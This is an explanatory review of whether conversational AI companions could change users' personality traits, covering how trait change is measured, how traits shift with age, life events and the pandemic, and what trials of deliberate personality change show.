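# Can Conversational AI Change Its Users' Personalities?

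## What personality traits are and how change in them is measured

A personality trait is a relatively lasting pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that differs between people. For example, someone who worries more than most people probably did so a year ago too. Psychologists once regarded traits as nearly fixed in adults. They now think traits can change, although Jackson and Wright (2024), in *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, judge that the change is often modest when it happens. Whether talking to AI systems can change traits is a newer question and is still unsettled.

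The question matters because so many people use conversational AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Many of them presumably only want help with tasks such as rewriting an email. But some people talk daily, for months, to an AI companion, which is a conversational AI designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. If those conversations change traits, they may do so in people who did not seek the change and are not watching for it. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 US adults how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents expected personality to change less than nearly all the others.

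### The Big Five

Most research on the subject uses five broad traits, known as the Big Five. People high in extraversion tend to start conversations with strangers. People high in agreeableness tend to do favors, such as covering a colleague's shift, without keeping count. People high in conscientiousness tend to pay their bills promptly. People high in neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, tend to lie awake worrying about things like a remark from their boss. People high in openness tend to seek out new experiences, such as an exhibition by a painter they don't know. Each trait is a matter of degree, and most people are somewhere in the middle on most of them.

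Researchers measure personality traits with questionnaires. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, developed one with 60 short statements that complete the phrase "I am someone who", such as "worries a lot" or "keeps things neat and tidy". The respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait has twelve statements, and its score is the average of their ratings. Six of the twelve describe the opposite of the trait ("tends to be quiet" for extraversion) and are scored in reverse, so a respondent who agrees with everything scores in the middle rather than at the top.

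### State, self-concept and trait

Suppose a woman has a pleasant chat with an AI companion, feels outgoing afterwards and rings a friend. Her outgoingness that evening is a state, which is how a person feels or behaves at a given moment or over a few days. The next day she fills in a questionnaire and agrees strongly that she is "outgoing, sociable", though a month ago she would have ticked the neutral box. Her self-concept, which is her own picture of her traits, has now changed. There is good reason to say that the trait itself has changed only if she generally behaves like a more outgoing person for the next year, for example by accepting more invitations and speaking up more at work.

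A user's mood, self-ratings and behaviour can each change without the others. A good mood may pass within days. If her AI companion is chatty, her self-ratings may drift towards its manner, which researchers call self-concept alignment. She may then call herself outgoing and still turn down every invitation. Her behaviour could also change before she notices.

In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) measured states and self-concepts separately in 165 people who took an eight-week course meant to raise emotional stability and extraversion. Every week, participants rated themselves on a scale from "stressed" to "relaxed" for the past seven days. At longer intervals, they rated general statements about themselves with no time frame, such as "is relaxed and handles stress well". Both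 kinds of rating rose. Participants whose weekly ratings of emotional stability rose also came to describe themselves as more stable in general. The team found no such link for extraversion.

Much of the literature refers to a questionnaire score as the trait. This does little harm when nothing has altered how people see themselves, but it is riskier in studies of conversational AI, which may regularly comment on a user's character. Those comments could change how users answer the questionnaire without changing the trait.

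### Averages, rankings and the size of a change

Researchers most often report mean-level change, a rise or fall in a group's average score. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another, and researchers measure it as the correlation between first and second scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place, while one near 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. Extraversion scores for five invented people, on the 1-to-5 scale, show how much the two measures can differ.

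| Person | At the start | A year later, case A | A year later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Cleo | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Dan | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Eva | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Correlation with the start | | 1.0 | −0.1 |

In case A, everyone has become slightly more extraverted and their ranking has not changed. In case B, the average is the same, but Ana has gone from the least extraverted of the five to the second most extraverted.

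Real groups fall in between. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to 12 years and found a pattern close to case A, with small declines in all five averages and correlations of .66 to .80. Among the medical students in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, average openness hardly changed in six years, but the correlation was only .62, so a fair number of students had changed rank. Not all of these changes in rank reflect real changes in personality. When Soto and John gave students the same questionnaire twice, eight weeks apart, the correlations were only .76 to .84, probably mostly because people answer a little differently from one day to the next.

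If an AI companion made reserved users more reserved and sociable users more sociable, the average and the ranking could both stay the same while the spread of scores widened. A study of AI users therefore has to measure change in individuals as well as in the group.

Researchers express the size of a change as a standardised effect, d, which is the difference in scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the average). In an Internet sample of 1,000 people, Soto and John found a standard deviation of 0.80 points for extraversion, so a change of d = 0.3 is 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 points. Since the score averages twelve answers, this is about the same as raising three of them by one point each. The last column below assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

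| d | Points on the 1-to-5 scale | Answers (of 12) that move one step | Where a person who started exactly average ends up, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | about 1 | ahead of 54 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | about 3 | ahead of 62 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | about 5 | ahead of 69 |

Standard deviations for the five traits range from 0.62 to 0.87 in Soto and John's samples, so the same effect size equals a slightly different number of points for each trait. Women in the Internet sample scored higher than men on agreeableness by d = 0.35, but the two groups still overlapped heavily. The medical students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 in six years, a large change. A shift of 0.1 amounts to one changed answer. Detecting it takes a large sample, and nobody could tell it from noise in a single person.

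### What each kind of measure can miss

Most of this research relies on self-report, which is cheap and draws on things people know about themselves that nobody else can observe. But it measures how people see themselves, and that view can be distorted. People also tend to give answers that make them look good. They judge themselves against those around them, so a student who joins a livelier group of friends may rate herself lower on extraversion without having changed. By the same logic, someone who spends every evening with a chatbot that never loses patience might conclude that she is short-tempered.

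An informant report, a rating by someone who knows the person well, avoids some of the problems with self-ratings. But informants usually see the person's behaviour only in some settings, and they do not see private experiences such as sleepless nights. Their view of the person may also be out of date. Soto and John compared self-ratings with a peer's ratings for 184 people and found fairly good agreement about what someone is like, with correlations from .42 for openness to .69 for extraversion.

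People who agree about what someone's personality is like may not agree about how it has changed. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self-other agreement on change in personality traits*, tracked 259 US college students for 18 months, along with friends and relatives whom the students had nominated as informants. Students' and informants' ratings agreed well at the start, but the changes they reported over the 18 months did not correlate on any trait. Some of this may be noise, since the averages barely moved and small individual changes are hard to estimate. However, *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (2026) similarly found that most of the apparent effects of life events on traits showed up only in self-reports or only in informant reports. These findings are a reason for caution about any claim about AI that rests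 on self-ratings alone.

Implicit tests are designed to measure personality without relying on deliberate self-description. In the implicit association test, participants sort words on a screen as fast as possible by pressing keys. If they are quicker when "me" words share a key with "calm" words than when they share one with "anxious" words, researchers infer that they associate themselves with calm. The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but critics dispute its reliability and what the reaction times mean. Küchler and colleagues used it alongside their questionnaires. Emotional stability rose clearly during the course on the questionnaires but did not rise on the implicit test. The team suggests that automatic associations may take longer to shift, but the participants may instead have partly learned a new way of describing themselves, and the data are not enough to tell which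 explanation is right.

Behavioural records, such as phone logs, location traces or samples of recorded speech, do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they do not record motive or feeling. A man who starts going to twice as many parties may have become more extraverted, or he may dread them and go because of a new sales job.

### Changes that only look like effects

Even a good measure can register a change that the treatment did not produce. One cause is regression to the mean. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time, because part of an extreme score is chance. In Soto and John's data, the eight-week retest correlation for neuroticism is .81. If a study recruits people because they scored one standard deviation above average, they should score about 0.81 standard deviations above it eight weeks later, even without treatment. That is an apparent improvement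 of d = 0.19, as large as some of the effects at issue here.

To check whether people would have changed without the programme, researchers usually use a waitlist control, a comparison group that they measure at the same times but that gets the programme later. If the waiting group also changes, the programme did not cause that change. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, an analysis of data from a coaching-app trial, uses this check. People who wanted to change and were still waiting for the app showed no change towards their goals, although that group was small and waited only four weeks.

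A waitlist control group does not prevent demand effects, which are changes in participants' answers caused by their sense of what the researchers expect. People who have just spent eight weeks on a course in emotional stability know what the final questionnaire is for, and people on the waitlist know they have not taken the course yet.

### When a change counts as AI changing personality

A finding has to meet three conditions: the change lasts, it appears in something besides the person's own ratings, and the AI caused it.

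There is no fixed number of months after which a state counts as a trait. A reasonable test is to measure again some months later, preferably after the person has stopped using the AI, because regular chats could keep renewing a mood that looks like a trait. Follow-ups can show that one change lasted while another mostly faded, as happened with the younger adults in Küchler and colleagues' course. Their average emotional stability rose from 2.86 before the course to 3.22 at the end, and was 3.24 a year later. Their extraversion rose from 3.21 to 3.44 and then fell to 3.29 a year later, though only 48 of the original 80 were still answering by then.

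Ratings from an informant are better evidence if the informant doesn't know about the AI use, since a sister who has heard about the user's new AI companion may be watching for its effects. If only the self-ratings change, the AI may still have changed how the user sees herself, which could matter a good deal to her but is a different finding from a change in her personality.

Causation is the hardest of the three to establish. People choose whether to use a companion app, and those who do may be lonelier than others or already going through some change in their lives. Random assignment addresses this problem if the comparison group is maintained for the whole period the claim covers. In Küchler and colleagues' trial, the waitlist comparison covers only the weeks of the course, so there is no untreated group to compare with the twelve-month results. A companion app trial of the same length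 would have to keep some participants from using the app for a year, even though they could easily download it.

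## How traits change on their own over the life course

A researcher who finds that AI users' traits changed over a year still has to work out how much they would have changed without the AI. Traits shift gradually with age even in people who aren't trying to change, and they may shift faster after someone starts a first job or during a pandemic. Researchers can estimate these changes from longitudinal studies, which measure the same people repeatedly.

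### Ageing

Between about 20 and 40, people on average become more conscientious, more emotionally stable and more assertive. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) found this by pooling 92 samples. It split extraversion into an assertive side, which rose mainly in young adulthood, and a sociable side, which rose in adolescence and fell in old age. Openness also rose in adolescence and fell in old age, while agreeableness changed only in old age. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) pooled newer studies with 242,542 participants and found changes in the same general direction. The total change over a lifetime was slightly smaller than in earlier estimates, though emotional stability rose more.

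Changes this slow are hard to measure with short studies. Replication Index's *The black box of meta analysis* (2019), a blog post critical of the older evidence, points out that half a standard deviation over 40 years is only about d = 0.12 per decade, and less over the shorter periods that many studies cover. The post places more trust in large panel studies that survey thousands of people repeatedly for a decade or longer.

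Wright and colleagues have since analysed eight such panels, with 166,971 people in the US, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They estimated an average score for each year of age from 15 to 90. Their model accounted for the survey year and each person's generation, to avoid mistaking historical changes for effects of age. The results below are in standard deviations.

| Trait | Net change, age 15 to 90 | Average per decade | Total movement, up and down |
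|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −0.10 | 1.29 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | +0.03 | 1.48 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | +0.06 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.05 | 1.43 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.07 | 1.58 |

The last column adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls from one year of age to the next. Conscientiousness changes a good deal over a lifetime but ends only 0.48 higher, because falls at some ages offset rises at others. Some of that change is probably error, since the sum includes every fluctuation in the yearly estimates.

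The averages per decade are close to an older rule of thumb. *The Myth of Lifelong Personality Development* (Replication Index, 2021) cites a review by Costa, McCrae and Löckenhoff that puts the change at about one T-score point per decade. T-scores have a standard deviation of 10, so this is d = 0.1.

Ageing typically moves a group's average by about 0.01 or less in a year. The pace is uneven, however, and the largest one-year rise in conscientiousness that Wright and colleagues found was 0.11. Researchers could probably ignore ageing in a one-year study of companion users in their fifties, but not in one of 20-year-olds. The usual pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. The Mexican-origin adults whom Atherton and colleagues followed declined slightly on all five traits, including the two that usually rise.

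Rank-order stability increases as people grow up. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 correlations from 152 longitudinal studies, adjusted to a common interval of 6.7 years between measurements. The average correlation was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70. Bleidorn and colleagues, using later studies, found little increase after 25, so stability may level off earlier than psychologists used to think.

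A correlation of .74 over nearly seven years is not much lower than the one Soto and John found after eight weeks, so much of the apparent reshuffling in middle age may be noise. Researchers could also use this kind of correlation to look for an effect of AI. If a companion app changed some users a lot and others hardly at all, the correlation between earlier and later scores should be lower among users than among non-users of the same age, even if the two groups' averages matched.

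### First jobs, marriages and divorces

A new job requires someone to turn up on time every day, and psychologists have long suspected that such demands change personality traits. In *Life Events and Personality Change*, Bühler, Orth and colleagues (2023) pooled 44 studies with 121,187 participants. For each of ten life events, they calculated the standardized change (d) in people's average trait scores from before the event to after it. The two measurements were about two and a half years apart on average.

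This calculation includes any change ageing would have caused. About a third of the studies had a comparison group of people who had not been through the event. In those samples, subtracting the comparison group's change reduced the average size of an effect only from 0.10 to 0.09.

Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, applied a stricter method to data from seven panels and 196,256 people. They compared each person's scores around the time of an event with that person's scores at other times, after removing the usual trend with age. The table lists every statistically significant trait effect from the earlier study and the largest from the later one.

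| Event | Bühler and colleagues, before to after | Haehner and colleagues, largest effect and when |
|---|---|---|
| New relationship | conscientiousness +0.15 | extraversion +0.04, year before |
| Marriage | openness −0.18 | conscientiousness +0.06, two years before |
| Birth of a child | extraversion −0.10 | openness −0.09, year after |
| Separation | none | agreeableness +0.08, two years after |
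| Divorce | conscientiousness +0.10 | conscientiousness −0.09, year before |
| Death of a spouse | none | emotional stability −0.11, year before |
| Graduation | emotional stability +0.16 | openness +0.05, year before |
| First job (left), any new job (right) | conscientiousness +0.28 | conscientiousness +0.05, year after |
| Unemployment | emotional stability +0.10, conscientiousness −0.06 | emotional stability −0.06, year before |
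| Retirement | none | none |

The effects in both columns are modest, but the two sets of results have little else in common. Both studies found that conscientiousness rises after people start work. The first-job figure of 0.28 comes from only 612 people, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.46. Haehner and colleagues had 33,363 people who started a job, but they counted job changes as well as first jobs, which may partly explain why their figure is much smaller. Both studies also found that openness falls after marriage, by 0.18 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

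Studies of divorce have found opposite changes in personality, which may be because they began measuring at different times. If conscientiousness dips in the last year of a failing marriage and then recovers, a study that first measures it during the dip will record a rise. Studies of AI companions could likewise mistake a recovery for an effect of the app. Someone who downloads a companion app in a bad month may look more emotionally stable half a year later only because the bad month is over.

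Life events affect life satisfaction much more than they affect traits. In Haehner and colleagues' data, life satisfaction was 0.47 standard deviations lower than usual in the first year after the death of a spouse and 0.26 lower in the second. The statistically significant effects they found on traits averaged 0.05. That average probably overstates the typical effect, because it excludes the combinations of event and trait where they found no significant effect.

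If getting married shifts average trait scores by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, a claim that a few weeks of using a chatbot shifted them by half a standard deviation needs unusually good evidence.

### Whether spouses and friends grow alike

An AI companion is more like a partner or a friend than like a job, so the closest human parallel is what happens to people who spend years together. Spouses may resemble each other because people choose partners who are already like them, so to test whether spouses have influenced each other, researchers need to check whether the resemblance grows.

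Spouses do not seem to grow more alike in most personality traits during marriage. Humbad, Donnellan and colleagues (2010), in *Is spousal similarity for personality a matter of convergence or selection?*, studied 1,296 married couples and found that those who had been married longer were generally no more alike than those married for less time, except in aggression. If badly matched couples tend to divorce, longer-married couples should be more alike even when nobody has changed, so the lack of a difference is stronger evidence against convergence than it first appears.

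Borghuis, Denissen and colleagues (2017), in *Big Five personality stability, change, and codevelopment across adolescence and early adulthood*, followed 2,230 young people in the Netherlands between the ages of 12 and 22. Friends' traits did not become more alike over time, and neither did siblings'. A change in one friend did not predict a later change in the other.

These findings are a reason to doubt that closeness alone makes people's traits more alike, or that any convergence within one AI conversation would build up over months. They are weaker evidence about an AI companion that is available at any hour and adjusts to its user, because no spouse or friend behaves quite like that.

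### The pandemic

Sometimes traits shift across a whole population at once. In *Change in five-factor model personality traits during the acute phase*, Sutin, Luchetti and colleagues (2020) tested 2,137 US adults in early February 2020 and again about six weeks later, as the coronavirus spread. They expected neuroticism to rise, but it fell. Conscientiousness did not change.

The team then used the Understanding America Study, the University of Southern California's internet panel. In *Differential personality change earlier and later in the coronavirus pandemic*, Sutin, Stephan and colleagues (2022) compared 7,109 members' scores during the pandemic with their earlier scores. Neuroticism was again lower in 2020, by about 0.1 standard deviations, but not in 2021–22. By then the other four traits had fallen by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations, roughly the change expected over a decade under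 the rule of thumb.

Young adults changed most. By 2021–22, conscientiousness among people under 30 had fallen by about 0.22 and agreeableness by 0.17, while neuroticism had risen by 0.11. These changes reverse the usual pattern at that age. Among people over 65, none of the five traits differed significantly from its earlier level by then. Wiebke Bleidorn, who was not part of the team, told Science News that experiences are much more concentrated in youth, so young people had more to miss (*The pandemic may be stunting young adults’ personality development*).

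The apparent delay in the pandemic's effects could partly reflect differences between the people who answered the questionnaire in 2020 and those who answered in 2021–22. Each member answered in only one of these periods. The later group had only 1,885 people, who were younger than the rest and less conscientious to begin with.

The early fall in neuroticism also shows that people's self-concept can diverge from their feelings. Other studies found that symptoms of anxiety and depression rose during the first year of the pandemic. Sutin and colleagues suggest that people who saw fear all around them may have judged themselves calm by comparison, and that they may have blamed the virus rather than their own character for their distress.

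### The fall in conscientiousness among young Americans

In August 2025, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used newer data from the same panel to report "a sustained erosion of conscientiousness", especially among young adults (quoted in Elezea, *The troubling decline in conscientiousness*, 2025). The article's graphs spread widely online, and critics soon disputed the size and cause of the decline.

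Grimoire Manor's *No, Conscientiousness Hasn't Collapsed Among Young People in Recent Years* re-examined the panel's raw averages. On a scale from 9 to 45, members under 40 averaged 35.51 in 2015–17 and 33.26 from 2023 onwards. The post calls this drop of 2.25 points (d = 0.40) very small because the passage of time accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores. The raw drop does look much smaller than the one in the newspaper's graphs, for which Burn-Murdoch had transformed the data.

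But a fall of 0.40 is not small for a personality change. It is nearly as large as the whole net rise in conscientiousness between the ages of 15 and 90 in Wright and colleagues' data. On the questionnaire, it means the average member lowered about two of nine answers by one step. That is a bigger shift than most life events produce, though "collapse" is too strong a word for it.

The critics' doubts about measurement are more convincing. Brent Donnellan, a personality psychologist consulted by Grimoire Manor, warned that the meaning of some questions may have changed when people began to work and study remotely. Sutin told the blog that she would like to see the change replicated before anyone makes too much of it. The blog's objection that an internet panel can only represent people who are often online is weaker, because the panel lends devices and internet access to members who need them.

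Burn-Murdoch named smartphones and streaming services as likely causes. The magazine Reason (2025) and the blog Grimoire Manor both object that the argument rests on timing alone. The blog also checked the panel's question about social media, which dates only from 2019, and found that use looked flat. This is little evidence against the theory, because the question is crude and the period short, but the *Financial Times* article offered no data linking conscientiousness to technology.

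Chatbots cannot explain the early part of the fall in conscientiousness, because Sutin and colleagues' data end in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, the average score across all ages in their sample had dropped from 36.65 in the first wave to 35.30 in the third (about d = 0.24), although some participants joined after the first wave.

The pandemic also does not account for all of that early drop. Sutin and colleagues estimated its effect on top of a steady decline of 0.22 points a year in their model. They treat this decline as ordinary ageing, but it amounts to 0.4 standard deviations per decade in a trait that usually rises slightly. A slow cultural shift might explain it, or people may answer differently when they see the same questionnaire again.

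Some of the later fall among the under-40s may have come after ChatGPT's release, but Grimoire Manor compares only one average from before that date with one from after it, so we can't tell how much. Neither Burn-Murdoch nor the critics compared people who use chatbots with people who don't. In a before-and-after study of young AI users in these years, researchers could easily have mistaken the general decline for an effect of the AI.

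### A yardstick for claims about AI

The figures below all come from self-ratings and cover different lengths of time. If a companion app shifted a trait by 0.1 in a year, that would equal the change over a decade of ageing but would be smaller than the change in young Americans during the pandemic.

| Change | Size in d | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A decade of ageing | 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the trait | Wright and colleagues |
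| First job | conscientiousness +0.28 | Bühler and colleagues |
| Any new job, a year later | conscientiousness +0.05 | Haehner and colleagues |
| Divorce, before to after | conscientiousness +0.10 | Bühler and colleagues |
| The year before a divorce | conscientiousness −0.09 | Haehner and colleagues |
| Pandemic by 2021–22, all US adults | −0.07 to −0.11 on every trait except neuroticism | Sutin and colleagues |
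| Pandemic by 2021–22, US adults under 30 | conscientiousness −0.22, agreeableness −0.17, neuroticism +0.11 | Sutin and colleagues |
| US adults under 40, from 2015–17 to 2023 onwards | conscientiousness −0.40 | Grimoire Manor |

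## Trials in which adults tried to change their own traits

Most people would like their personality to be at least a little different. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which 85 to 95% of participants wanted to move towards the socially desirable end of each Big Five trait. Psychologists call it volitional change when a person's traits change in a direction they have chosen.

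Trials of volitional change are a useful comparison for AI companions because the participants wanted to change and had a programme to help them. If their traits hardly changed, it would be harder to believe that casual chatting changes traits a lot. But someone who talks to a companion every day may spend far more hours on it than anyone spends on a course.

### Weekly goals and tasks

*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments with undergraduates. The students said at the start how they wanted their personality to change and filled in a personality questionnaire every week. In each experiment, a randomly chosen half of the students also got help with changing.

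In the first experiment, which had 135 students, the help was loosely structured. Students who got it wrote briefly about what their desired change would look like and listed three things they could do toward it in the coming week. A week later they rated their success from 0 to 100% and set new goals. Good Medicine's *New research describes effective ways of changing long-term personality traits* (2015), a blog post about the experiments, quotes some of these goals, such as "talk to more people" and "stay organized". Jarrett's *You can change your personality at will* (2015) reports that students who got the help changed less in the direction they wanted than students who didn't.

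In their second experiment, with 151 students, Hudson and Fraley gave more specific help. They coached half the students to plan small, concrete steps, such as ringing a particular friend and suggesting lunch on Tuesday, and to write if-then plans, such as calling their mother whenever they felt stressed. This time, the coached students gained more than the control group in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Both groups reported on their everyday behaviour, so keeping track of it can't explain the difference.

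The gains were modest and were measured by the students' self-reports. The evidence for concrete plans also comes from one small experiment, which Hudson and Fraley designed after the first had failed.

In both experiments, students who wanted to change a trait tended to move in that direction even without help. Hudson, Briley and colleagues later examined whether wanting to change was enough or whether people also had to act on it. They followed 377 students in personality psychology courses for a 15-week semester. Each student chose one or more traits to work on and accepted challenges each week from a list of 50 per trait. A typical challenge for extraversion was "introduce yourself to someone new". The following week, students reported how often they had carried out each challenge.

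Students who completed more challenges tended to change more, but accepting more challenges did not predict change. By this account, an AI companion that urges a shy user to go out would make her more extraverted only if she went.

However, the study did not randomly assign students to complete their challenges. A student who was already becoming more outgoing would have found it easier to talk to strangers, so the change in personality may sometimes have come before the completed challenges. Only 115 students were still answering in the fifteenth round.

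### Therapy and passing low moods

Psychotherapy has produced much more evidence than these student experiments. It is also a closer parallel to AI companions in one respect, because it is mostly conversation and few therapists set out to change traits. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) pooled 207 studies that measured traits during treatment, mostly clinical. Trait scores changed by d = 0.37 over an average of 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. Patients with anxiety disorders changed the most and those in treatment for substance use the least.

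One objection is that therapy only lifts a passing low mood. People often seek help when they feel worst, and a depressed person may describe herself as more anxious and withdrawn than she usually is. Her neuroticism score would then fall as she recovered, even if the trait hadn't changed.

The best test would be to track mood and traits side by side and see whether the change in mood accounts for the change in traits. Too few studies had the data for this. In an article for clinical psychologists, Brent Roberts, who led the review, gives three indirect arguments instead:

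- In randomised experiments, treated groups changed more than control groups.
- The effect also appeared in a handful of studies of people who were not in distress, and so had no low mood to recover from.
- Follow-ups well over a year after therapy ended showed no sign that the gains were fading.

Roberts calls none of these arguments definitive and concludes only tentatively that therapy changes traits. The first argument rules out recovery that would have happened anyway, but a treatment can beat a control group by improving mood without changing traits. The third is weaker than it looks, because someone who recovers from depression may return to her usual self and stay that way. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the few studies of people who were not in distress.

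The change was also puzzlingly fast. Most of it came in the first month of therapy, and it levelled off after about three months. Roberts points out that no existing theory of traits predicts change that fast, but an improvement in mood would easily explain it.

### Pooling the trials of volitional change

*A systematic review of volitional personality change research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) collected the studies of people trying to change their traits. The review could pool results from only seven intervention studies, including the PEACH trial of a coaching app. All the programmes taught participants something about personality, and nearly all had them set goals. The table shows the pooled results alongside two comparison figures from the review's supplement.

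| Change | Size in d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change over three months | 0.04 | not given |
| Three months of strongly wanting to change, without a programme | 0.14 | not given |
| From before a programme to its end | 0.219 | 0.005 to 0.433 |
| From before a programme to a later follow-up | 0.365 | 0.14 to 0.59 |

The gains appear to have lasted after the programme ended, though the intervals are wide enough that the effect could have grown or shrunk considerably. Most of the apparent growth at follow-up comes from comparing different sets of studies. Only some studies had a follow-up, and those had larger effects to begin with. In those studies, the change was already 0.31 at the end of the programme.

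Results for individual traits are even less certain. The programmes shifted extraversion by 0.38, neuroticism by 0.33 and conscientiousness by 0.31, but the intervals for neuroticism (−0.17 to 0.83), agreeableness and openness all include zero.

Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn derived the figure for wishing alone from an earlier analysis of students' weekly self-ratings. It describes someone whose wish to change is one standard deviation stronger than average. They calculated that people with an average wish to change would move by about 0.08 in three months, and that the stronger wish adds only about 0.06 to this.

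The figure for ordinary change is probably too high. The reviewers extrapolated it from studies whose measurements were about four years apart on average, and ageing usually moves a group's average by only about 0.01 a year.

The pooled effects are changes from before a programme to after it, so they include any change that would have happened without the programme.

### Evidence beyond questionnaires

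The eight-week course that Küchler and colleagues studied was more intensive than most of these programmes. Participants met weekly for two hours in groups of five to twelve, with two trainers. The first four sessions dealt with stress and emotions, and the rest with social skills. Between sessions, they had daily tasks such as written reflections and planned social encounters. The team excluded people who were in psychotherapy or scored high on depression or anxiety, so recovery from an illness is a less likely explanation for the gains.

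Emotional stability rose by about 0.65 standard deviations on the questionnaires, roughly three times the average in the review. It did not rise on the implicit association test, but extraversion did. Twelve months later, extraversion was still above its starting level on that test, although the questionnaire scores had mostly fallen back.

This makes it harder to argue that automatic associations are just slow to change. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, a Springer Nature Communities post by a member of the team, raises the same problem. It adds that another recent study did find changes in emotional stability on implicit measures, so the missing effect may be specific to this course or its participants.

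Extraversion scores on the questionnaires rose about twice as much in the first half of the course as in the second, which is also odd because the social skills sessions came in the second half. Perhaps meeting a group of strangers every week was good practice, or perhaps people on a course expect to improve and rate themselves accordingly from early on. The analysis cannot separate these explanations, because it leaves out the waitlist group.

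Küchler and colleagues expected younger adults to change more than older ones, because personality changes faster in early adulthood. They found no such difference between participants aged 19 to 42 and those aged 50 to 78. The older group's emotional stability rose from 2.85 to 3.28 during the course and was 3.35 a year later, close to the younger group's scores. Older participants did more of the weekly tasks (d = 0.77), which may have made up for slower learning. They had also volunteered and paid a fee to work on themselves, so they may not be typical of their age group. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that only young users of AI companions could change.

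### When the waiting group improves too

The most serious challenge to this literature comes from *What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025). Its three studies, with 2,094 people in total, tested two three-month online programmes. One encouraged self-improvement, to bring participants closer to the person they wanted to be. The other encouraged self-acceptance, which might bring people closer to their ideals by making those ideals less demanding.

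In the first study, which had no untreated group, both programmes seemed to work. Participants described themselves as less neurotic, more extraverted, more conscientious and more satisfied with their lives than before. Their ideals hardly changed, even in the self-acceptance group. By the standards of many earlier studies, these results would have counted as a success for both programmes.

The second study added a waitlist control group of 174 people. The table shows the change in each group's average over three months on the 1-to-5 scale, calculated from the study's published averages.

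| Trait | Self-improvement | Self-acceptance | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Extraversion | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Agreeableness | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Openness | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.06 |

People who were still waiting improved about as much as those who took part, and the changes in the groups did not differ statistically significantly. The same was true for life satisfaction and self-esteem.

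The trial could still have missed a small benefit. If people's scores three months apart correlate at about .8, as scores eight weeks apart did in Soto and John's data, the margin of error for the neuroticism comparison is about 0.13 standard deviations either way. The self-improvement programme's advantage was 0.07, so the true advantage could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.2.

In the self-improvement groups, there was also little sign that people who said they practised more often changed more. Only two of ten comparisons (five traits in each of two studies) were significant at the usual threshold. This fits poorly with the finding that completed challenges predict change, although Krämer and colleagues asked people to look back over three months, while Hudson, Briley and colleagues counted specific tasks every week.

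The third study compared different kinds of control group to find out why people improve while waiting. Neuroticism fell by 0.06 and 0.16 points in two of the groups but barely changed in the third, going from 3.03 to 3.04. The third group was also more satisfied with life from the start, and its satisfaction stayed the same. Krämer and colleagues suggest that how researchers describe a study to recruits might be responsible, by affecting both who joins and what they expect.

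An advertisement for a programme to change your personality probably appeals most to people who are going through a difficult time or have just resolved to improve their lives. Many of them would improve over the next three months whatever the researchers did. Others may rate themselves more favourably because they expect to improve, or because they sense that the study is about improvement. Some may start to behave differently as soon as they sign up, which would be a real change but not one caused by the programme.

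The third study gives little support to another possibility, that comparing your actual self with your ideal self is enough to start change. This seemed possible because many programmes use the comparison as an exercise. Ratings of the ideal self were published for only one of the two groups that improved, yet the other group improved at least as much on neuroticism.

### Which earlier results this weakens

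The waitlist result most weakens the evidence from studies that only compare people before and after a programme. Averaged over the five traits, Krämer and colleagues' waiting group changed by about 0.13 standard deviations in the desired direction. Subtracting that from the pooled effect of 0.219 in Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn's review leaves about 0.09. This is a crude estimate because the seven studies recruited different people in different ways, but it shows how much of the pooled effect could have come from something other than the programmes.

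The waiting group's ratings changed by almost exactly the 0.14 that the reviewers attribute to people who strongly want to change, which also casts doubt on the effect of wanting alone. In both cases, people had told researchers they wanted to change and then rated themselves again. Their answers might have shifted even if nobody who knew them would have noticed a difference.

The evidence for Küchler and colleagues' course is stronger. Its participants gained 0.65 in emotional stability, more than four times the waiting group's gain of 0.15. People who paid for a course and met their trainers every week may have had stronger expectations of change, but those expectations would have to be much stronger to explain the whole gain. The course's gain in extraversion, which was smaller and mostly faded, is more doubtful.

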